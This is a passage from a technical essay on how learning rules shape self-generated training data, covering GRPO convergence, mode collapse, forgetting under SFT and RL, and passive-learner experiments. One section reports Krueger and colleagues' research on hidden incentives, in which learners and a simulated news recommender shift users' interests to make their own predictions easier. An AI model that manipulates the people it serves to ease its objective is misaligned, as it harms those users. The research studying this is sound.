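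However, Perdomo and colleagues' inequality does not guarantee that a GRPO run will converge. The loss of a large neural network lacks the required curvature, and the model strongly influences its training data because it writes all the answers it trains on. The phrase example illustrates the difficulty. A model that never uses the phrase is stable because retraining leaves it unchanged, but if the phrase appears even occasionally, its odds grow by 10% per round.

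### When a new training procedure changes the data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training procedure can lead a learner to change its own data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by the learner's own behaviour. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its audience until their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

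In the first of two small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the best immediate prediction is 0 for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces later errors. In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. The learner's objective includes only the immediate reward, so it should defect.

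Ordinary gradient learners behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners now often sacrificed immediate performance to get easier data later. This happened more with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

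Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, without population-based training. A sceptic could say that population-based training adds a goal of its own, because it selects learners by their results at the end of an interval, and those results depend on earlier moves. The Q-learner also considered only the immediate reward, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happened because of the data it produced. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although defection was better after either move. The other two runs learned to defect, so chance mattered as well as the rule.

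The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

A proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that they rarely benefit from changes they made earlier. It greatly reduced the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender. All these environments were tiny, and the researchers built them to contain the incentive, so the results show that a procedure can have this effect but not how often it does in practice.

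### Three claims about loops

At least three claims could be meant by the statement that the learning rule determines the data, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the data are not an independent variable. This follows directly from the loop equations and is hard to dispute, but it does not imply that the learning rule has a large effect.

A recorded dataset can still capture much of the learning rule's effect. Suppose the developers in the phrase example save all 50 filtered batches. The phrase rises from 1.1% to 54% over the record, and a new model fitted to the last batch would use it just as often. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in real language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, they report that SFT on the saved rollouts of an RL run, in their original order and without the rewards, closely reproduced the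 run's progress. Replaying the original RL updates on the same rollouts led to collapse, and changing the order of the batches changed where SFT ended. So training on a record can recover most of what a model learned, but only with a suitable learning rule and batch order.

However, a record cannot show what a different rule would have produced. The developers who sampled once have a file in which 1.1% of answers contain the phrase, and they cannot tell from it that resampling would have given 54%. So although the claim is wrong about what happened in a run, it is right about what would have happened under another rule, which a developer needs to know when choosing one.

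We can't test the boldest claim, that the rule matters more than the data, in an intact loop, because we can't vary each while holding the other fixed. It makes more sense to compare the rule with the outside inputs. In the phrase example, a neutral filter leaves the share at 1% under every schedule. A filter that keeps answers with the phrase only 0.9 times as often as other answers cuts the share to about 0.005% after 50 rounds of fresh samples. The filter determines whether the phrase spreads or disappears, and the schedule determines how far this goes in 50 passes, so neither matters more in any good sense.

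### Whether the reward fixes where training ends

Even granting all of this, one could object that the reward and environment determine where training ends, while the learning rule affects only the speed. The phrase example seems to support this. If training never stops, any schedule that keeps resampling eventually brings the phrase into nearly every answer. The phrase reaches half of the answers in 49 passes with sampling after every pass, and in about 2,400 passes with sampling after every 50.

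The best theoretical support for the objection dates from September 2026. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analysed a loop that samples answers from the policy, takes S gradient steps on them with each answer weighted by its reward, and then samples again. With S = 1 this is the simplest form of on-policy RL. With a large S it resembles STaR. If the model fits each batch exactly, the update is

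new probability = old probability × reward / average reward

This is the update in the phrase example, with rewards of 1.1 and 1. Wang and colleagues proved that for every fixed S the policy converges to the best answer if the steps are not too large and resampling continues indefinitely. The gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. S affects only the length of an initial phase.

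But training budgets are limited, and the initial phase can be very long. Suppose the model can choose among K answers and initially gives the best one a small probability x. Wang and colleagues proved that, from some such starting points, on-policy training needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1). With a well-chosen S, the number grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x). If K is 3 and x is 0.001, these expressions equal 1,000,000 and about 6,900, although the actual numbers of steps also depend on constants not specified in the theorem.

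The delay arises because on-policy training changes an answer's score in proportion to how often the policy already gives that answer. A common, fairly good answer quickly gains probability at the expense of a rare, better one, which then receives almost no training signal. Closely fitting a reward-weighted batch avoids this. If the best answer earns a reward of 1 and the average reward is 0.7, the best answer's probability grows by a factor of about 1.4 at each refresh, however rare it is.

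In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer earned a reward of 1 and the next best earned 0.7. On-policy training improved quickly and then stayed near 0.7 for a long time, while training with S = 512 kept improving until it was close to 1. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had reported a similar delay in an experiment with three possible actions, where a poorly initialized policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from an inferior action. A developer who stopped training during such a delay would have a model that prefers the wrong answer, even though the rule had affected only the speed of learning.

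The convergence theorem also applies to a much simpler problem than language-model training. It assumes a single question, a separate adjustable score for each answer, unlimited samples and positive rewards. It also assumes that exactly one answer is best, and this assumption is the weakest part of the objection.

### When many answers are equally good

A mathematics problem may have several valid solutions, and each can be worded in thousands of ways. A checker that looks only at the final result gives them all the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward. Such a policy could always give the same correct answer, or it could give all of them equally often. The reward doesn't favour either, so the outcome depends on the training process.

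Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.2 and wrong answers the rest of the time. If a filter removes the wrong answers and the model fits the remaining ones exactly, with unlimited samples, A then has a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. Repeating the process doesn't change these probabilities. With ordinary policy-gradient steps, both answers have the same advantage, but A's score rises faster because A is more common. The ratio of A to B starts at 3 to 1 and keeps growing until the model almost never gives B. Both methods start from the same policy and approach perfect accuracy, but they differ in how often the model ends up giving each correct answer, not only in how fast it learns.

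With finite samples, training can favor one correct output even when all of them start out equally likely. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO started with three equally likely correct outputs and collapsed onto whichever happened to get ahead. The others are then unlikely to recover, since an output with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts. For one variant of policy gradient, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) identifies which of the equally good policies training will reach.

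Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue instead, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, that the objective of maximising average reward causes collapse whatever the optimisation algorithm. This claim is too broad, because their proof assumes gradient steps on the scores, and exact fitting reaches the same maximum while keeping the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1. Their remedy is also evidence that the learning rule plays a large role. It divides each reward by how often that outcome appears among the sampled rollouts, which changes how rewards are converted into weight changes but not the rewards the environment assigns. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up mostly in one, while the modified version reached all four.

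Language models show the same tendency. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with several correct solutions and a program to tell them apart. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, a model with 3 billion weights became more accurate during RL while its correct answers converged on a single colouring. The researchers compared three RL algorithms on five kinds of task, and the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. They then saved one example of each correct solution the model had found and trained the model on these examples equally often, alongside the usual RL. Both accuracy and variety rose, although every correct answer still received the same reward.

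These runs made only eight passes through the training problems, so they can't show where endless training would lead, but they show that the final model in a run of ordinary length depends on more than the reward. The objection is strongest when one answer clearly gets a higher reward than the rest and training lasts long enough to find it. But a checker that tests only the final number gives the same score to all solutions that reach the right number, whatever their tone, layout or reasoning. The starting weights, the learning rule and chance then determine which kind of solution the model produces.

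## Experiments that give one learner another learner's data

The claim that the learning rule determines the data can mean that self-generated data are not an independent variable, that a record of those data leaves out part of what the learning process contributed, or that the rule matters more than the data. Researchers can test the claim about records by training a second learner on the data from the first learner's run, with no influence over those data. If the second learner does as well as the first, the record contained everything that affected performance.

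### Active and passive kittens

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran an early version of this test with kittens in 1963. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a study of Held's research, the kittens grew up in the dark except for three hours a day over eight weeks, when pairs of them shared an illuminated carousel. One kitten walked freely and pulled the other along through a mechanism that gave both equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens treated the two sides differently, but the passive ones showed no sign of telling them apart. Held and Hein concluded that visual perception needs self-generated movement to develop.

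That conclusion may be too strong. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* suggests that the passive kittens may have seen exactly what the active ones saw, but never had the chance to learn which movements suited what they saw. If so, the shared visual input was enough for seeing but not for acting.

### Paired agents on Atari games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up the same arrangement with programs that play Atari video games. Their learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward would follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, called the "greedy" action, and occasionally takes a random one. It stores its last million steps in a buffer and trains on batches drawn from that buffer.

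In the tandem experiment, an active agent played and trained as usual, while a passive agent only trained. Both had the same architecture and learning rule and trained on the same batches in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights. The active agent learned to play, but across 57 games the passive agent generally did not. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy choices differed in more than 75% of states on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent normally took, but less similar for other actions.

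An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 8, but an agent estimates that moving right is worth 11. If that agent is playing, it goes right, scores 8, and training lowers the estimate. If only the passive agent has this error, the active agent nearly always goes left, so the batches contain almost nothing about going right and the passive agent's estimate can stay at 11. The passive agent then goes right every time when it plays in a test. The active agent's data corrects the active agent's mistakes but can leave the passive agent's different mistakes uncorrected.

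If the two networks had started with identical weights, they would have received identical updates and stayed identical. To study agents that start out the same, Ostrovski and colleagues therefore used a second design, the forked tandem. They trained one agent normally for part of its budget, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. The copy was already a good player, and its new data came from the policy it started with. As it trained, its policy changed while the frozen agent's stayed the same, and its scores soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

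In another experiment, both agents played, and the second agent trained on batches that mixed games from both. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the second agent's data came from its own games, and disappeared at 50%.

These experiments are good evidence that a record can leave out something important, since the same data and learning rule produced one competent agent and one incompetent one. They do not show that the rule matters more than the data, because both agents used the same rule.

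### Bootstrapping, coverage and generalisation

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations for the passive agent's failure. The first was bootstrapping, which means that a DQN trains partly on its own estimates. The target for an action is

r + γQ̄(s′, a*)

where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next state, a* is the action the network rates highest there, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. An inflated estimate for one state can therefore raise the estimates for the states that lead to it. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network did greatly overestimate some actions, and the errors grew during training.

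To test this explanation, the researchers gave the passive network targets computed by the active network. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. In the forked design, they replaced bootstrapping with supervised learning, training the copy to predict the rewards that actually followed each action. Its predictions on the recorded games were accurate but its play still collapsed, so the problem can occur without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping makes it worse.

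Data coverage had more effect. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Making the game itself random, so that it sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one, made no substantial difference. Ostrovski and colleagues had expected this, because such repeats add no new actions to the data. A larger buffer, with games from a wider range of past policies, mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Extra training on the same batches made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply learning too slowly.

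Poor coverage does so much harm because neural networks generalise. A table with a separate entry for every state and action would become accurate given enough data about each entry. In a network, a change that improves the estimate for a common action can worsen the estimate for a rare one. To test this, the researchers let the passive agent share some of the active agent's layers and trained only its remaining layers on the recorded data. The more layers it shared, the better it played, and it matched the active agent when it trained only its final layer. Replacing the RMSProp optimiser with Adam improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

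Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data, unless something else constrains the network. The evidence comes mostly from DQN and similar agents that learn the values of actions. Language models usually learn from text in a different way, and the same experiment can give different results with them.

### Forgetting in language models

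Most of the corresponding work on language models measures forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by SFT and some by RL, which for the language tasks was GRPO without a KL penalty. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for science from GPT-4o.

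The RL and SFT versions reached similar scores on the new tasks, but the RL versions kept nearly all of their earlier performance on unrelated tests as they learned, while the SFT versions lost much more. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the unrelated tests.

SFT and GRPO differ in who writes the answers, and also in whether wrong answers count against the model. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by comparing four methods on the science questions:

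| Who writes the training answers | Learns from correct and wrong answers | Learns from correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | GRPO | 1–0 REINFORCE |
| Other models, in advance | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 REINFORCE gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own fresh, correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. On-policy data therefore reduced forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. But the off-policy answers were both fixed in advance and written by other models, so this comparison doesn't show which property caused the forgetting.

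Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. This is surprising because measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

They established the pattern in a toy task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on whether digits were odd or even, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits either 0 or 4 and odd digits either 1 or 5. Both datasets were correct, but they led to different amounts of forgetting. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both of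 them, as well as RL, and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

If KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, training on a suitable fixed dataset should limit forgetting as well as RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the toy network least from its original probabilities, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and the two performed equally well on old and new tasks, to within noise.

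So in the toy task, training on a record could give the whole benefit of RL, which counts against the claim that a record must leave something out. This does not show that the data are independent of the learner, because someone had to know or train a particular model before they could write either dataset. The ideal labels were calculated from the original network's own probabilities, and the teacher's outputs came from an RL run.

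### Whether RL finds the nearest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why RL moves the model so little. Suppose that an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to

π† = argmin KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and the minimum covers every policy that the model can represent and that gives only correct answers. Of all the perfect policies, RL would then find the one closest to where it started.

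The proof treats each round of training as two steps. The first step discards the wrong answers from the current policy, which leaves the closest distribution to that policy that contains only correct answers. The second step fits the model to that distribution. Repeating the two steps leads to π† if the fit is exact every time, or if the errors shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite.

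The model in the earlier example gives correct answers A and B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Removing its wrong answers leaves a policy 0.32 bits from the starting one. A policy that always answered A would be 0.74 bits away, and one that always answered B would be 2.32 bits away. SFT on data from a teacher that always answers B would train the model toward always answering B, although that policy is no more accurate than the other two.

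Ordinary policy-gradient steps don't meet the theorem's condition in this example. They almost eliminate B, so they end near 0.74 bits rather than 0.32. The theorem therefore describes a method like STaR, which filters answers and fits them closely, better than it describes GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not in general have the geometry the proof requires. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that RL favours correct answers the model already gives often, whereas a fixed dataset may favour ones it almost never gives. In this example, even "always A" is much closer to the starting policy than "always B".

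### Sampling once and sampling every epoch

*Retaining by Doing*, from a group at Princeton, repeats the comparison on more models and tests how fresh the data need to be. The group trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and Countdown, a number puzzle. For ordinary SFT, a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers, and a filter kept the correct ones. The group then measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives both in percentage points, and a negative drop means the model improved on the other tasks.

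| Model and training task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
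| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT produced the largest gains on instruction following, but its drops on other tasks were larger than RL's in every row. REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, often learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages can't be the main protection against forgetting. Removing the KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

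Some of these drops may not reflect lost knowledge. In a separate test of chat quality, judges preferred the original Llama model's answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. That rate fell to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown but was 42.0% after RL. Training on number puzzles is unlikely to erase everything a model knows about conversation, so the SFT model had probably stopped answering normally. Earlier studies cited in the paper suggest that a little retraining can restore abilities a model seems to have forgotten.

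The most informative comparison trains a model on text it wrote itself. In "Self-SFT", the starting model answers each prompt five times, a filter keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them for two epochs (passes through the data). Self-SFT still caused forgetting, so forgetting doesn't require text from another model. After training on general knowledge, a Llama model with 1 billion weights dropped 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 when the larger model wrote the answers and 0.3 with GRPO. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the corresponding drops were 14.0, 11.9 and 0.5.

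Iterative-SFT instead has the model write new answers at the start of each epoch. The researchers used it to train two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge. It reached about the same accuracy as SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT start from the same weights and use the same kind of loss and filter, but they refresh the data on different schedules. Iterative-SFT also ran for as many rounds as it needed, so the amount of training wasn't the same. Even so, this is strong evidence that the data in a loop are not an independent variable. The first batch is the complete dataset for Self-SFT, but a developer who kept only that batch could not tell from it how the model would turn out with resampling.

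The Princeton researchers also saved the answers that a model wrote during a GRPO run and trained a second model on them with SFT. The second model improved slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. This is the language-model counterpart of the toy experiment with an RL-trained teacher, and it fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that SFT on saved rollouts closely reproduces an RL run. This is probably because the saved answers come from many stages of training, so the second model learns the changes in small steps that it could have taken itself.

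### How fresh the data must be

An epoch on the instruction-following set, which had about 13,000 prompts in batches of 128, takes around a hundred steps if each prompt contributes one answer. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, a model trained to write shorter solutions lost accuracy even when it generated new data every 50 steps. The safe refresh interval therefore depends on the task, and shortening solutions probably requires fresher data because it changes the policy so much. With fresh answers throughout, a model with 1.5 billion weights cut its average solution on five mathematics tests from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

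The method in that paper also makes it unusually easy to compare RL with SFT, because the same formula covers both. The paper starts with GRPO and removes the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the average reward. If correct answers within the length limit get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the result is the SFT gradient on the answers that earned 1. Apart from a detail about length, the only difference from ordinary SFT is that the current policy keeps supplying new answers.

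The last two experiments, both small, show how sensitive the loop is. The first varies temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it writes. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its actual policy. At 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so a 60–40 split becomes 69–31. If the model fits those samples exactly and samples at 0.5 again, the split becomes 84–16, and after a third round 96–4, even though no filter or reward favours either answer. In the paper's runs, temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 made solutions far too short and accuracy fell, while temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5 made training unstable.

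The other experiment varied the length used to divide each answer's gradient. Dividing by the answer's own length gives more weight to the tokens in short answers, and both answer length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of the longest answer in the batch kept training stable. Both versions used the same filter, and with a dataset fixed in advance they would also have trained on the same data. In a loop, however, the choice of divisor changed what the model wrote next, and so changed the data for every later step. The learning rule can therefore have a large effect on the data.

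### Disagreements about the cause of forgetting

*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both find that on-policy data reduce forgetting, but they differ on how well KL divergence predicts it. Across the small models in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks was only 0.52. That figure pools tasks whose KL divergences are on very different scales, which makes any relationship look weaker. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT produced a KL divergence of 61 on instruction following and 1,255 on Countdown, yet the drops were similar, at 26.2 and 24.2 points.

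The disagreement remains within a single task, however. On general knowledge, Self-SFT changed both small models less than ordinary SFT did (KL divergences of 39 against 48 for Llama and 3 against 9 for Qwen), but it caused more forgetting in both. KL divergence separates GRPO from the two kinds of SFT well, but is worse at ranking those two against each other.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a more direct exception. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on science questions, and the RL version forgot less than the SFT version even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. Of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for the task, the RL version still used about 68% and the SFT version 52%. But this is weak evidence about RL in general, because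 it comes from one model and compares SFT with SFT followed by RL. The extra training may account for the larger KL divergence.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. They trained a Qwen model that reads images on seven tasks in a row. With SFT, accuracy on the science task fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end, and the score on MMMU, a general test with images, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. With RL, the MMMU score rose to 54.2%. The learning rate (the step size) in the RL runs was one-tenth of that in the SFT runs, which could account for some of the gap. The other two papers are more convincing on this point because Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for each method, and the Princeton researchers found that SFT with a small learning rate forgot less but could not reach the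 same accuracy on the new task.

Both papers also read an earlier version of Lai and colleagues' work as crediting the RL algorithm itself, either its use of wrong answers or its way of estimating advantages. The results for 1–0 REINFORCE and plain REINFORCE count against this explanation. In a June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues instead emphasise that RL learns mainly from questions the model can already sometimes answer, and makes few harmful updates on questions beyond its ability. This is closer to the on-policy explanation, since a model that never produces a correct answer gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. But it can't be the full explanation, because Self-SFT also leaves out every question the starting model couldn't answer, and it still caused severe forgetting.

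*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that particular tokens, rather than SFT itself, cause most of the forgetting. These are tokens to which the model gives a low probability while confidently predicting something else. They are common in fixed SFT data but rare in a model's own rollouts. When the researchers excluded them from the loss, forgetting almost disappeared on their tests. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit of on-policy data by changing how the learning rule treats a fixed dataset. The tokens to exclude would still depend on the model, because another model would make different confident predictions.

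Forgetting also depends on what the dataset leaves out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model that can produce old or new behaviour. The best fit to the SFT data gives the old behaviour a probability equal to its share of the examples, which is zero if they all show the new behaviour. So human-chosen data can also prevent forgetting, at least when developers know which abilities they want to keep.

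RL does not always prevent forgetting either. The Princeton researchers ran simulations with bell-shaped curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy could have only one peak, a version of RL lost more of the old curve than a version of SFT, 0.70 against 0.64. With two peaks, which they consider more realistic, RL kept the old curve nearly intact. But when they moved the new task further from anything the policy already did, RL began to cause forgetting too.

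### Why imitation can work where value learning fails

An Atari agent failed when trained on another agent's data, yet a language model did almost as well when trained on text saved from another model's RL run. The two learners have to learn different things from the data, so these results need not conflict.

A DQN estimates the value of every action and chooses the one with the highest estimate. A single overestimate for an action that the data barely cover can change what the agent does, and taking the maximum tends to select such errors. SFT makes the recorded answers more likely without comparing them with answers that no one tried, and a filter has often already removed the bad recorded answers.

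If missing information about untried actions causes the failure, supplying it should help the passive agent. Ostrovski and colleagues did this by training the passive network to copy all of the active network's estimates, including those for actions the active agent didn't take. This greatly reduced the gap, and closed it in some games. Similar starting weights are less likely to explain the difference between the language-model and Atari results. Pairs of language models in these experiments usually start from the same weights, but the forked Atari agents did too, and they still collapsed.

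Sheng and colleagues found the same contrast within language models, where SFT on saved rollouts worked but replaying the RL updates did not. RL updates also lower the probability of wrong answers, which shifts that probability to other outputs. When the current policy writes the next batch, any new mistake appears in the data and receives a low reward. A recorded batch can only correct the mistakes of the model that wrote it, much as the active Atari agent's games could only correct that agent's mistakes.

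This comparison and the ones between SFT and 1–0 REINFORCE don't establish whether the learning rule or the data matters more in general. Here, the record was held fixed, and changing the rule made the difference between success and collapse. SFT and 1–0 REINFORCE use almost the same loss, and the difference in their results comes from the source of the answers.

Imitation also has a weakness, because a dataset about one task provides no direct guidance about the model's other abilities. The damage appears where the data give little guidance, which means rarely chosen actions in Atari games and unrelated tasks in language models. According to *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT can be very efficient when the situations in the data are close to ones the model reaches by itself. It becomes risky when they are far away, especially under heavy training, so whether a dataset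 is safe depends on which model trains on it.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports training a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google on the same demonstrations, which Qwen3-32B had written. The Gemma model forgot across a much broader range of tests, while the Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because only the Gemma model had already been through instruction training. Still, no one could have predicted the difference from the demonstrations alone.

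## Model collapse: loss of variety under repeated training on unfiltered outputs

Most of the loops described so far use a reward or filter to favour some outputs over others. Model collapse can occur without either, because repeated random sampling tends to remove rare outputs and move the model away from the original data. Whether and how fast it happens depends heavily on how much old data developers keep and how much human data they add.

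### How random sampling removes rare outputs

As the phrase example showed, a rare output can disappear for good if one small batch lacks it. Without a filter, the chance that 100 samples contain no copy of an output with a probability of 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This risk depends on the expected number of copies, not the percentage. An output with one expected copy in a quadrillion samples is also missing about 37% of the time, while one with ten expected copies is missing only about once in 22,000 attempts. Real language models can sometimes produce text they never saw in training, so a missing output may return.

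Common outputs drift too. Take a model that gives outputs A and B equally often and trains on 10 samples per round. The first sample might contain six As and four Bs, which makes the next model 60–40. The following sample starts from 60–40, and nothing pulls the model back towards an even split. If p is the probability of A, then p(1 − p) measures variety: it is 0.25 for an even split and 0 when only one output remains. After a round with n samples, its expected value is

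E[p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p)

With 10 samples per round, the average product of the probabilities of A and B falls by 10% per round, from 0.25 to about 0.087 after ten rounds. Each run eventually produces only A or only B, at random. Each outcome occurs in half of the runs, so A's probability averaged over many runs stays at 0.5. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that it reduces any list of possible outputs to one, and that common outputs are the most likely to remain.

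Bell curves behave similarly. Suppose a model learns only the mean and variance of n numbers, then generates n new ones from a bell curve with that mean and variance. If it estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n per round, which is again 10% for ten samples. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to 0 with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs with huge variances offset many with tiny ones. With ten samples, the variance in a typical run falls by about 11% per round.

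They also proved that the expected distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not the vanishing tails. The mean wanders far mostly in rare runs. In nearly every run it settles down, because its steps get smaller as the variance shrinks. I would therefore put more weight on the approach of *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which defines collapse by the probability that a single run drifts, since a developer of a large language model usually gets only one run.

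Collapse to a single output can take a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples per round times the entropy of the starting distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they argue, people could train trillions of models before noticing. Rare content disappears long before this last stage of collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurs only a few times can therefore disappear within a few rounds, even if the corpus is enormous.

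### Limited capacity, optimisation and early stopping

Sampling error disappears with unlimited samples. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish it from two other errors that do not.

One error comes from the model's limited capacity. Suppose half of the real data cluster around −2 and half around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the model can represent only a single bell curve. The best-fitting curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. It produces values near 0 about 3.3 times as often as the real data do, and more data won't correct this. But refitting a bell curve to unlimited samples from itself changes nothing, so on its own this error occurs only in the first round.

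The other is optimisation error, which occurs when training misses the best fit the model could represent, for example because of the choice of loss or the biases of gradient descent. It belongs to the learning rule and can recur in every round. Extra capacity can help, but it can also hurt by letting the model reproduce sampling noise more closely. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

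The way a model generates its outputs can add yet another error. Diffusion models usually stop removing noise slightly early, because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a little noise remains in each output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, assumed that everything else works perfectly and asked where repeated training would lead. If a share r of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the model converges to

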